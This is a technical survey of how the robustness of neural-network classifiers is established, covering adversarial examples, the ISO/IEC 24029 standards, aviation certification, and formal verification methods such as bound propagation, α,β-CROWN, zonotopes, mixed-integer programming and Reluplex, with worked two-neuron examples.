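# Formal verification, simulation and classical testing as ways to establish the robustness of machine-learning systems, and their limits

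## What it takes to show that a learned system is robust

In machine learning, a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets a program's behaviour from examples. A learned system is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably under a stated range of changes to its input or surroundings. Robustness matters most where errors can injure people, as in aviation, driving and medical diagnosis. Developers in these fields often have to demonstrate it to someone else, such as a regulator, before the system goes into use.

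To show that a learned system is robust, developers can prove mathematically that a network obeys a rule, attach a statistical guarantee to its outputs, inspect what those outputs depended on, test the network much as they would test other software, or run it in a simulator. Each method has limits. Proof and inspection work mainly on simple inputs, and simulation campaigns often have no defined distribution of test cases and no defined stopping point.

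Robustness is hard to show partly because of how the word is defined. ISO/IEC (2021), the first part of the international standards series 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, counts an AI system as robust if it can go on performing as well as before "under any circumstances". No evaluator could check that if it is taken literally, so a usable claim of robustness has to name the changes it covers.

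### From pixels to labels

Much of the research concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. The second part of the series, ISO/IEC (2023), treats an image classifier as a mathematical function that takes the pixel intensities, computes a probability for each class and returns the label with the highest probability. Here x is the list of numbers that makes up the image, and f(x) is the label. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has three numbers per pixel, so x contains 150,528 numbers, each typically between 0 and 255. A neural network is such a function, built from layers of simple arithmetic units with weights that the training procedure adjusts.

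This construction does not guarantee that two images that look alike will receive the same label. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from the aviation, rail and car industries, reproduces an example of the kind that Szegedy and colleagues made famous in 2014. Adding a faint pattern of noise to a photograph makes the network label it an ostrich, though a person sees no difference. Szegedy's team found such patterns by using optimisation to search for the smallest change r to an image x for which f(x + r) = l, where l is a chosen wrong label. The changed image, x + r, is an adversarial example.

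Tiny changes to an input can add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and outputs "car" if the total is above zero. Changing one number by 2 moves the total by 0.02. Raising every number that has a positive weight by 2 and lowering every other number by 2 moves the total by about 3,000. If the changes of 2 have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 8. These figures do not apply to real networks, which are more complex, but real networks can also be far more sensitive to a deliberately chosen change than to a random one of the same size.

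### Natural variation, shift and attack

Inputs vary naturally even when the task stays the same. ISO/IEC's Part 2 gives the example of a medical scanner that takes several images of one patient. The patient moves slightly, the light in the room changes, and image processing adds noise, so no two images are identical. A network that reads them should give the same answer each time.

Shift is a change in the kind of input that arrives, or in how often each kind arrives. The draft third part of the series, ISO/IEC (2025), describes a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany and then used by Austrian speakers. Shift can also occur when every input is of a familiar kind. If a system performs differently on male and female voices, its overall performance will change when the proportion of male speakers rises from 50% to 80%.

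A shift can occur even when new data are collected in the same way as the old. Delseny and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, by carefully following the original collection methods. The best recognition models of the time lost 3–15% in accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11–14% on the new ImageNet images. The researchers found no visible sign that the models had overfitted the old test sets, and suspected that small differences in how people had labelled the pictures caused the drop.

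Unlike natural variation and shift, a deliberate attack involves someone choosing an input because it causes an error. The attacker may know the network's weights, or may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. The goal may be a particular wrong label, any wrong label, or just lower confidence. (Attacks that corrupt the training data or copy the model are separate problems.) How often the system will fail is a sensible question for natural variation and shift, but a low failure rate on random inputs gives little assurance against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random.

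### Local robustness and the size of a change

The most widely used formal definition concerns a single input. A classifier f is locally robust at x, for a chosen distance ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The condition requires every input within distance ε of x to get the same label as x. These inputs form the perturbation set. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns the 150,528 changes into one number for the size of the whole change.

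The two most common norms are L∞ and L2. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The L2, or Euclidean, norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to many dimensions. An L∞ limit of 2 allows every number in the image to change by up to 2 at the same time. If all 150,528 numbers change by 2, the Euclidean size of the change is 2 × √150,528, or about 776. A Euclidean limit of 776 would therefore allow this faint overall change, but it would also allow nine numbers to jump from 0 to 255 while the rest stay the same, since that change has size 765. The L∞ limit of 2 rules out such bright specks.

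Even the faint version includes too many images to run the network on each one. If pixel values are whole numbers, each can stay the same or move up or down by 1 or 2. That gives up to five options per value and as many as 5^150,528 images, a number with more than 105,000 digits.

The task does not determine the norm or the value of ε, so people have to choose them. An image of a car rotated by five degrees still shows the same car, but the rotation can change many pixel values enough to put the image outside any small L∞ or L2 limit. ISO/IEC allows for this in Part 2 by letting the perturbation set take other forms, such as all rotations of the original image by up to 5 degrees. Delseny and colleagues list finding an acceptable measure of similarity between images as an open problem, and warn that the sets analysts define only approximate what happens in the world.

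Local robustness also doesn't require the network's classification to be correct. A network that classifies a lorry as a car meets the condition if it does so for every image in the set. A network that classifies everything as a car meets it at every image and for every ε. Evaluators therefore normally start from images that the network classifies correctly, and measure accuracy separately. Delseny and colleagues cite research that found a trade-off between standard accuracy and robustness to adversarial changes.

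A guarantee for one photograph does not extend to the next. A global property covers the whole input space, but it can't simply require the local condition everywhere, because any classifier that uses more than one label must switch between labels somewhere, and inputs very close to the switch will fail the condition. Global properties need another form, such as "whenever the inputs lie in these ranges, the output must be one of these". Part 2 gives the example of air traffic collision avoidance, where each input has a meaning and engineers can state its valid values. A single pixel value has no such meaning, and nobody knows how to define street scenes as ranges of pixel values. This is one reason most work on images is limited to local claims.

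### Why the usual case for software does not carry over

Engineers have certified aircraft software for decades without these methods. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, defines robustness as the extent to which software continues to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. As Delseny and colleagues describe it, developers write down how the software should respond to abnormal conditions, review the design and code for the necessary mechanisms, and write tests for cases such as invalid values and failed sensors. A reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise that code.

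The first difficulty in showing that a learned system is robust is specifying what it must do. Delseny and colleagues illustrate this by trying to define "pedestrian". One dictionary offers "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but the dictionary then defines "person" as "human", and further definitions never produce anything a program could check against pixels. Developers use machine learning for such tasks largely because they cannot write the rule. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes functions that developers infer from data instead of coding them from requirements. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that the usual process of breaking requirements down into more detailed ones may not fully describe learned behaviour.

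The training data take the place of the missing requirement. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) say in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that the data encode the requirements. A gap in the data is therefore a gap in the specification, and it is easy to overlook because no document will record, for example, that the training images contain no wheelchairs.

Reading the code does not help much either. The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies, adds and applies a few fixed functions. A reviewer can confirm that it does so correctly, but the network's behaviour depends on the combined effect of a huge number of weights, none of which corresponds to a decision that anyone made. For the same reason, engineers learn little from the share of code that the tests have executed. That share is useful in ordinary software because different inputs run different branches, but in a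 neural network most inputs run the same code, and almost any single image brings the share to 100%. Testers of ordinary software also group inputs that the program should treat alike and try a few from each group, but Delseny and colleagues consider such groups extremely difficult to define when the input is a set of pixels.

Engineers can still use some older methods to check a network's implementation for numerical overflow, or to confirm that each arithmetic unit computes as designed. But there is no accepted way to establish the higher-level property, that the network does what its users need. Working group WG 114 of EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, is drafting ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aeronautical systems, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

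### Three different claims

Evidence about robustness can support three claims, and much confusion comes from treating a weaker claim as a stronger one. An input is a violation if it is in the perturbation set and the network gives it a label that the specification does not allow.

The claim that no violation exists in a set of inputs covers every input in the set, including those nobody has tried. A single counterexample refutes it. Only the smallest sets can be checked exhaustively, so proving the claim for a larger set requires a mathematical argument about the network.

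"Violations are rarer than a stated rate" is a claim about probability, so it allows some violations. Unlike the first claim, it requires a probability distribution over inputs. For a system in use, that distribution is the operational profile, the mix of situations the system will meet.

When a search for violations finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough and clever the search was. In a 2021 white paper, Delseny and colleagues observed that new attacks had broken each published defence against adversarial examples within a few weeks, although the defenders had presumably tested their work before publishing it. They concluded that a failed search does not prove local robustness.

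Suppose a tester draws 10,000 images at random from the L∞ set described above, with a limit of 2, and the network labels all of them correctly. Because the draws were random, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of the images in the set are violations. The number of images in the set has more than 105,000 digits, though, and 0.03% of that number still does. The result may be good evidence about random sensor noise of that size, but it is very weak evidence about whether an attacker could find a violation.

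### Which methods support which claim

The ISO/IEC 24029 series divides the methods into three families. According to Part 1, statistical methods check whether measured properties reach a target threshold, formal methods check whether properties are provable over the domain of use, and empirical methods use experiment, observation and expert judgement to assess how far the properties hold in the scenario tested. The families correspond roughly to the three claims.

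| Claim | Family | What the evaluator has to supply | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation exists in the set | Formal | A mathematical model of the network, a perturbation set and a precise property | Every input outside the set |
| Violations are rarer than a stated rate | Statistical | A distribution to sample from, a maximum rate and a confidence level | Rare violations, and any mismatch between the samples and real use |
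| No violation found | Empirical | A record of the trials and the conditions they covered | Everything that nobody tried |

The match is only rough. A formal method can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result (see Part 2), and an inconclusive result supports none of the three claims.

The statistical methods in ISO/IEC's draft Part 3 measure different things. Some estimate the probability of a violation and compare it with a limit that the evaluator has set beforehand, which is almost exactly the second claim. Others compare performance on ordinary data with performance on altered data, so the result depends heavily on how well the two datasets represent the conditions of interest. Another method measures adversarial robustness by running known attacks, with a cap on the size of the change, and counting the misclassified inputs. The count shows how often those attacks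 succeeded, and a better attack could raise it. The draft describes methods that estimate a violation probability as "not sound", meaning that they can pass a network that violates the property. However, they can sample far more of the input space than a proof can cover, and any counterexample they find is genuine.

The parts of the series also differ in status. Part 1, from March 2021, is a technical report that gives background. Part 2, from August 2023, is a full international standard. ISO/IEC closed the vote on Part 3 on 28 April 2026, and it was still a draft when ISO listed the committee's work in June. The list showed no further parts, although ISO/IEC had received a proposal in May 2024 for a Part 5 to extend the methodology to other kinds of AI algorithm.

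The draft Part 3 also gives no numerical thresholds for sufficient robustness. It requires the organisation to set its own before the assessment and to justify them by the task, the domain and existing good practice. Two developers could follow it, choose different thresholds for the same kind of system, and reach opposite verdicts on the same measurements.

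## How a verifier proves a property of a neural network

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a perturbation set and a specification of the outputs allowed for each input. It tries to prove that the network meets the specification on every input in the set, and returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown". A "violated" verdict comes with a counterexample, an input that breaks the specification, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "proved" or "violated".

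Researchers developed most of these methods for networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up to get a number z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). When z is positive, the neuron is on and outputs z, and when z is negative, it is off and outputs 0. If no neuron switches between on and off within a box of inputs, the network is a linear function there, and its highest value can be found with one line of arithmetic. Verification is difficult when some neurons do switch.

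### Encoding the question

Two neurons are enough to show every step. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2.

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. The perturbation set is every input within L∞ distance 1 of the point (0, 0).

Verifiers read the network and the specification from files. The annual competition for these tools uses the ONNX format for networks and the VNN-LIB format for specifications, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A VNN-LIB file states the conditions a counterexample must meet, rather than the property itself. In this example, the conditions would be that x1 and x2 are between −1 and 1 and y is above 2.5. If no input meets these conditions, the property holds.

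Local robustness of a classifier can be expressed in the same form. The network computes a score for each class, and the label stays "car" as long as the score for "car" minus the score for each other class stays above zero. With ten classes, there are nine such differences. Subtraction is linear, so the verifier can add it to the network as a final layer and then check whether the lowest value each difference can take is above zero.

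### Looking for a counterexample

A single counterexample disproves the property, so many verifiers begin with a quick search for one. They start from some input and repeatedly move it in the direction that raises y fastest. At (0.3, 0.1) both neurons are on, so y = 2x1 = 0.6, and raising x1 raises y. The search soon reaches the edge of the square at x1 = 1. There y = (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2 for every value of x2, so the search cannot raise y any further.

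If the property had been y ≤ 1.9, any point on that edge would be a counterexample and the verdict would be "violated". The search has found no counterexample to y ≤ 2.5, but this does not prove that the property holds. The verifier must now compute a number that y provably cannot exceed.

### Bounding the output

Interval arithmetic is the way to bound y that takes the least computation. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y ≤ 4. This bound is correct but too weak. For y to reach 4, both expressions would have to equal 2 at the same input, but the first requires x2 = 1 and the second requires x2 = −1. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it tracks each neuron's range separately and ignores that the neurons share inputs.

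A linear relaxation keeps some of that link. It replaces the bent ReLU function with straight lines that contain it. Suppose the verifier knows that z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, so that the neuron is unstable: on for some inputs in the set and off for others. The ReLU function equals 0 at z = l and u at z = u, and the straight line through those two points never falls below it, so

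h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example l = −2 and u = 2, and the formula becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1 for both neurons. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, which interval arithmetic could not exploit. But 3 is still above 2.5, so a verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown". The bound is loose because the line lies above the true function. At the input (1, 0), both sums equal 1 and each neuron outputs 1, while the line would allow 1.5. The gap is largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l), which is 1 here. It would be half that if z ranged only from −1 to 1. A smaller perturbation set helps by narrowing the ranges and by leaving fewer neurons unstable, since a neuron that is on or off throughout the set needs no relaxation.

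The verifier needs a lower bound on a neuron when a later layer gives that neuron a negative weight or when the specification limits the output from below. Any line h ≥ αz is valid if the slope α is between 0 and 1. To bound y from below, a slope of 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2x1, which can be as low as −2, while a slope of 0 gives y ≥ 0, the true minimum. DeepPoly picks the slope by a fixed rule, described by Urban (2024) in *Formal Verification of Machine Learning*. The slope is 1 if z ranges further above zero than below it, and 0 otherwise. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead improves the slopes step by step with the gradient methods used to train networks. These adjustable slopes are the α in α-CROWN. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time. Adjusting the slopes does not tighten the bound y ≤ 2.5, because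 both weights are positive and only the upper lines matter.

In a network with more layers, the verifier starts at the output and works back:

1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. This leaves a linear expression in the z values of that layer. Each z is a weighted sum of neurons in the layer before, so the verifier substitutes again, and continues down to the inputs.
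4. It ends with an expression of the form a·x + c. Over all inputs within L∞ distance ε of a point x0, the highest value is a·x0 + c + ε(|a1| + |a2| + …).

In the example a = (1, 0), c = 2 and ε = 1, which gives 3 again. Researchers call this bound propagation. The lines at each neuron depend on l and u, so the verifier first has to find those values by treating the neuron as the output. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) adds a second layer after the same two neurons, and one neuron in it has the input h1 + 3h2. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 8 for that sum, while the linear bounds give 2x1 − x2 + 4, which is at most 7. Tighter ranges in one layer reduce the slack in the next layer's relaxations.

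An example from Urban's lecture shows that the choice of method can determine whether a proof succeeds. The goal is to prove that one of a small network's two outputs is always larger than the other. Interval arithmetic gives ranges of 0 to 10 and −4 to 4, which overlap, so it can't prove this. Carrying each neuron as a linear expression narrows the ranges to 2 to 8 and −1 to 1, which no longer overlap, so the property is proved. When Urban adds another ReLU layer, the same technique gives 0 to 5 and 0 to 1 and fails. DeepPoly, which uses upper and lower lines, gives 2 to 5 and 0 to 1 and proves the property for the larger network.

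A linear-programming solver can use h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line together, which confines z and h to a triangle. No convex relaxation that treats each neuron separately is tighter for the same l and u. This relaxation still gives 3 here, because x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and h1 = h2 = 1.5 satisfy all the constraints. Xu and colleagues note that well-chosen slopes give the same bounds as the linear program when both use the same ranges, and can give tighter bounds when the verifier also uses the slopes to improve the ranges in earlier layers.

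### Splitting into cases

To get below 3, the verifier can consider separately the inputs for which a neuron is on and those for which it is off. Within each case that neuron is exactly linear and its slack disappears. Branch and bound alternates between splitting and bounding:

| Case | Upper bound on y as an expression | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| h1 off | h2 alone | 2 |
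| h1 on | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 | 3 |
| h1 on, h2 on | 2x1 | 2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | x1 + x2 | 2 |

Splitting on h1 settles the "off" case, where the bound is 2, below 2.5. The bound in the "on" case stays at 3 because at the input (1, 1) h1 is 2 and the line for h2 still allows a value of 1, although the true value is 0. Splitting the "on" case on h2 lowers the bound to 2 in both parts. The verifier never had to split the "off" case, so three cases cover every input in the square, instead of the four possible combinations of on and off. Each case has a bound below 2.5, which proves the property.

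In general, the process stops when every open case has a satisfactory bound, the search finds a counterexample, or time runs out. The order of splits affects how many cases the verifier has to examine. One common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would improve the bound, then splits the neuron with the highest estimate.

A verifier can also split the range of an input. In the example, cutting the range of x2 into four equal strips proves the property without fixing any neuron, with a bound of 2.3 in the two inner strips and 2.4 in the outer two. This works well when the network has few inputs. According to *Fast and Complete*, it cannot scale to inputs like CIFAR-10 images.

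### What α,β-CROWN adds

After a split, plain bound propagation can treat the split neuron as linear, but it still takes the highest or lowest value over the whole square, including inputs that do not belong to the case. Before any split, slopes of 0 gave y ≥ 0. In the case where both neurons are on, y = 2x1, which falls to −2 over the whole square, so the split seems to have made the bound worse.

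Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, fixed this with one extra number β for each split neuron. In the case where both neurons are on, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least zero. Subtracting non-negative multiples of them from y can therefore only lower it, so any lower bound on

y − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2)

is also a lower bound on y. With β1 = β2 = 1 the expression is exactly 0, and the verifier recovers y ≥ 0. As with the slopes, every non-negative β gives a valid bound, and the verifier looks for good values by gradient steps.

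The multipliers also help detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose the network had a third neuron, ReLU(−x1 − 0.5). If h1 and h2 are on, x1 is at least 0, and if the third neuron is on, x1 is at most −0.5, so no input turns on all three. Plain bound propagation would still compute a bound for this empty case, and if that bound did not meet the target, there would be no neuron left to split. Xu and colleagues pointed out that branch and bound using only these bounds is therefore incomplete, and they used a linear-programming solver where necessary to detect empty cases. Optimising β rules out many of these cases without the solver.

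α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines the adjustable slopes and multipliers with branch and bound. It also adds cutting planes, extra linear inequalities that remove impossible combinations of neuron values, and for smaller networks it can hand the problem to a mixed-integer solver. Its main advantage is speed. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at the same time, whereas linear-programming solvers are hard to run that way. Xu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 30 times over basic branch and bound with linear programming. Wang and colleagues reported up to three orders of magnitude on a common set of CIFAR-10 problems. The gain is in the cost of each case. The number of cases can still grow out of reach.

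### Zonotopes and star sets

Other verifiers describe the set of values that a whole layer can take, and push that set through the network one layer at a time. A zonotope is a set of the form

centre + e1g1 + e2g2 + …, with every e between −1 and 1,

where the g's are fixed vectors called generators. The pairs (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) form a zonotope with x1 and x2 in the role of the e's. It is a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), half the area of the square that interval arithmetic would use. The diamond excludes the impossible point (2, 2).

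Multiplying a zonotope by the weights gives another zonotope with no loss of precision. Applying a ReLU does not, so the verifier encloses each unstable neuron in a band between two parallel lines and adds a generator for the width of the band. The usual band here runs from z/2 to z/2 + 1, which puts y between −1 and 3. The upper bound equals that of the linear relaxation, but the lower bound is looser than 0 because the lines must be parallel. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes.

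A star set has the same form, but the e's can be constrained by any list of linear inequalities, not just to lie between −1 and 1. Kwiatkowska and Zhang list star sets under polytopes, the most precise of the three kinds of set they compare. The added inequalities let a verifier cut a set along the line where a neuron switches and represent both pieces exactly. In the example, cutting the diamond along both axes gives four pieces, in which the maximum values of y are 2, 2, 2 and 0. An approximate version avoids the cuts by adding the triangle's inequalities for each unstable neuron, and gives an upper bound of 3 on y. The number of exact star sets can double at every unstable neuron, and a verifier must solve a linear program to find how far a star set extends in a given direction.

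### Mixed-integer programming and SMT solving

A verifier can also write the whole network as constraints and leave the case-splitting to a general solver. In mixed-integer programming, some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a switch δ that is either 0 or 1, along with four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the constraints force h to be 0, and if δ = 1, they force h to equal z. Maximising y under these constraints gives exactly 2. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, combining the last two inequalities gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line of the linear relaxation. Solvers start from this relaxed problem and branch on the switches, so good values of l and u matter here too.

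SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers search for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. A ReLU with input z and output h becomes the condition that either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that this scales badly because the solver may end up trying every combination of on and off neurons. The solver in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) delays that choice. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by allowing z and h to violate the ReLU constraint temporarily while it repairs violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after repeated repairs have failed.

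In one illustration of Reluplex, a network with two hidden neurons returns its input unchanged for inputs from 0 to 1, and the question is whether the output can be at least 0.5. Reluplex sets the output to 0.5, finds that one neuron's value after activation, h, is 0.5 while its value before activation, z, is still 0, raises z to 0.5, and adjusts the network's input to 0.5. All the constraints then hold, so the search ends without splitting into cases. In a test on eight simple queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all of them in 2 to 93 seconds. The general solver Gurobi solved three, two of the four general SMT solvers solved two each, and the other two solved none. All eight queries had solutions, so this comparison does not measure how fast the tools prove that no solution exists.

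On the two-neuron network the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Upper bound on y | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | One pass through the network |
| Zonotopes | 3 | One pass, with another generator for each unstable neuron |
| Linear bound propagation | 3 | A backward pass for each neuron whose range it needs |
| Linear programming with triangles | 3 | A solver run for each bound |
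| Branch and bound, exact star sets, mixed-integer programming | 2, the true maximum | Up to 2^n cases for n unstable neurons |
| SMT solving | None, but it settles y ≤ 2.5 | Up to 2^n cases for n unstable neurons |

### Why the problem is hard in the worst case

The 2^n in the table may be unavoidable. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given network has any input that, together with its output, satisfies given linear limits, which amounts to asking whether a counterexample exists. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds them in polynomial time, and such an algorithm for one of these problems would give one for all of them.

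The proof shows that a fast verifier could solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle already known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues turn the formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, "not C" becomes 1 − c, and the clause becomes

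1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

This equals 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. Because of the ReLU, a clause with two or three true parts still counts only once. The network then adds the values of all n clauses. The total can reach n if and only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total stays below n would therefore decide 3-SAT quickly.

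Network inputs can be fractions, which leaves a loophole. With a = b = 0.5, the clause counts as satisfied although nothing in it is true. Katz and colleagues added neurons meant to keep each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that those neurons allow every value between 0 and 1. They repaired the proof with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which is the distance of x from ½ and, for x between 0 and 1, equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1. They also repaired the argument that solutions are quick to check, which had overlooked that a counterexample might need too many digits to write down. The theorem therefore stands, and they proved that it holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

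No complete verifier can be fast on every network unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm. Faster hardware does not change this, because each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases, and 300 unstable neurons can produce about 2 × 10^90 cases. A single input is enough to show that a property is violated, but a proof by cases that it holds may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

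The theorem does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Training does not normally produce networks that encode logic puzzles, and many neurons are stable over a small perturbation set. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem becomes polynomial if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the switching neurons rather than the linear arithmetic. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLU neurons each, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of them fixed the state of the rest. Even so, Reluplex needed 1.5 million splits and about 110 hours in total to check one property on 41 networks, and it ran out of time on four others.

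The theorem also does not restrict incomplete verifiers, because they sometimes answer "unknown". Bound propagation without splitting, for example, takes polynomial time on any network.

### Tighter relaxations from 2026

Better relaxations reduce the number of splits. In the example, all the slack comes from treating the two neurons separately. The sum |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| is twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so it is at most 2, and h1 + h2 cannot exceed this sum. Considering both neurons together therefore proves y ≤ 2 without splits.

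Semidefinite relaxations automate this kind of reasoning. The constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0 describe a ReLU neuron exactly, because the last one forces h to be either 0 or z. Linear relaxations have to drop that constraint because it contains a product of variables. A semidefinite relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable, arranges these in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products would be. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter relaxation. It writes the network in terms of non-negative quantities, whose products cannot be negative, so it also requires every entry of the matrix to be at least zero. It illustrates the gain on the same two neurons and objective, h1 + h2, where the stricter relaxation allows a smaller set of values.

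In Zhang and colleagues' tests on small random networks with two inputs, the stricter relaxation matched the exact mixed-integer answer in all but two instances, while the standard semidefinite bound grew looser as the networks grew. But the stricter relaxation requires a lot of computation, and solving it directly exhausted the computer's memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. They therefore solve a compressed form, whose solution time grows far more slowly with network size. Its solution is a valid bound only if a further check confirms that it is the best one, and that check currently requires solving another problem as large as the original. They leave open whether the relaxation stays exact for larger, trained networks.

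*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (July 2026) proves that the relaxation is exact for one-layer networks in which each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other, provided the pairs meet a further regularity condition. Image networks are far from meeting the input-sharing condition, because neighbouring neurons take input from overlapping patches of the image.

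When a perturbation has a Euclidean limit, the allowed changes form a ball, and a verifier that stores only a range for each neuron encloses that ball in a box. In n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for the 784 pixels of a standard image of a handwritten digit. SDP-CROWN, a 2025 method that brought semidefinite reasoning into bound propagation, avoids this looseness. But a layer's weights stretch and rotate the ball, and SDP-CROWN encloses the result in an ellipsoid lined up with the axes, which can be far too wide in some directions. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends SDP-CROWN to give tighter bounds. It keeps the stretched and rotated shape itself when computing the lines for each ReLU, and replaces the computationally demanding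 semidefinite condition with a stricter one that a graphics processor can check quickly.

The improvement is large on networks whose training did not deliberately limit how strongly they amplify changes. On one small digit-recognition network with a Euclidean limit of 0.25, α-CROWN verified none of the test images, β-CROWN with splitting verified 2.5% at an average of 147 seconds each, and the original SDP-CROWN verified 33%. The new method verified 90.5% without splitting, in about 4 seconds each, and 96.5% with splitting. An attack found counterexamples or errors on another 1.5% of the images, which left 2% undecided. α-CROWN and β-CROWN did poorly partly because the limit was Euclidean, whereas they were designed mainly for L∞ limits, where the perturbation set is a box.

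On a small network for CIFAR-10 photographs, with a limit of 32/255, the new method with splitting verified 49% of the images, compared with 12.5% for β-CROWN. The attack found no counterexample for 63.5% of the images, including the 49% that were verified. For the other 14.5%, the best of these verifiers found neither a proof nor a counterexample within 150 seconds.

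## Why proofs reach only simple inputs

The best verifiers leave some images undecided even on small CIFAR-10 networks, yet they often settle questions about aircraft collision avoidance in seconds. People often summarise this by saying that proofs work only for simple inputs. How well that claim holds depends on whether "simple" means that only a few input numbers vary, that the changes are small and centred on one example, or that someone can write the property as inequalities.

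### Where the cases come from

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows why small changes are easier. It computes y = h1 + h2, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). At the input (0.6, 0.1), the two sums are 0.7 and 0.5, so both neurons are on. If each input can change by up to ε, each sum can change by up to 2ε. The second neuron can therefore switch off only if ε is above 0.25, and the first only if ε is above 0.35.

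| ε | Unstable neurons | Cases | True maximum of y | Linear bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | h2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.85 |
| 0.4 | h1 and h2 | Up to 4 | 2.0 | 2.15 |

At ε = 0.2 the network reduces to y = 2x1, so the bound is exact. At ε = 0.4 the verifier may have to consider all four on/off combinations of the two units, though no input in the range turns both off.

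A network with k unstable neurons can produce up to 2^k cases. Fifty such neurons can produce about 10^15, which would take 36 years to check at a million cases per second. Branch and bound avoids most of this work when its bounds are tight enough to settle many cases at once, so looser bounds leave more cases to check.

Loose bounds also get worse with depth. Suppose the next layer contains the neuron ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2.1). At ε = 0.4, h1 + h2 never exceeds 2.0, so this neuron is always off. But the linear bound allows 2.15, so the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable and relax it, and the extra slack widens the ranges in the following layer. In a deep network this can happen at every layer.

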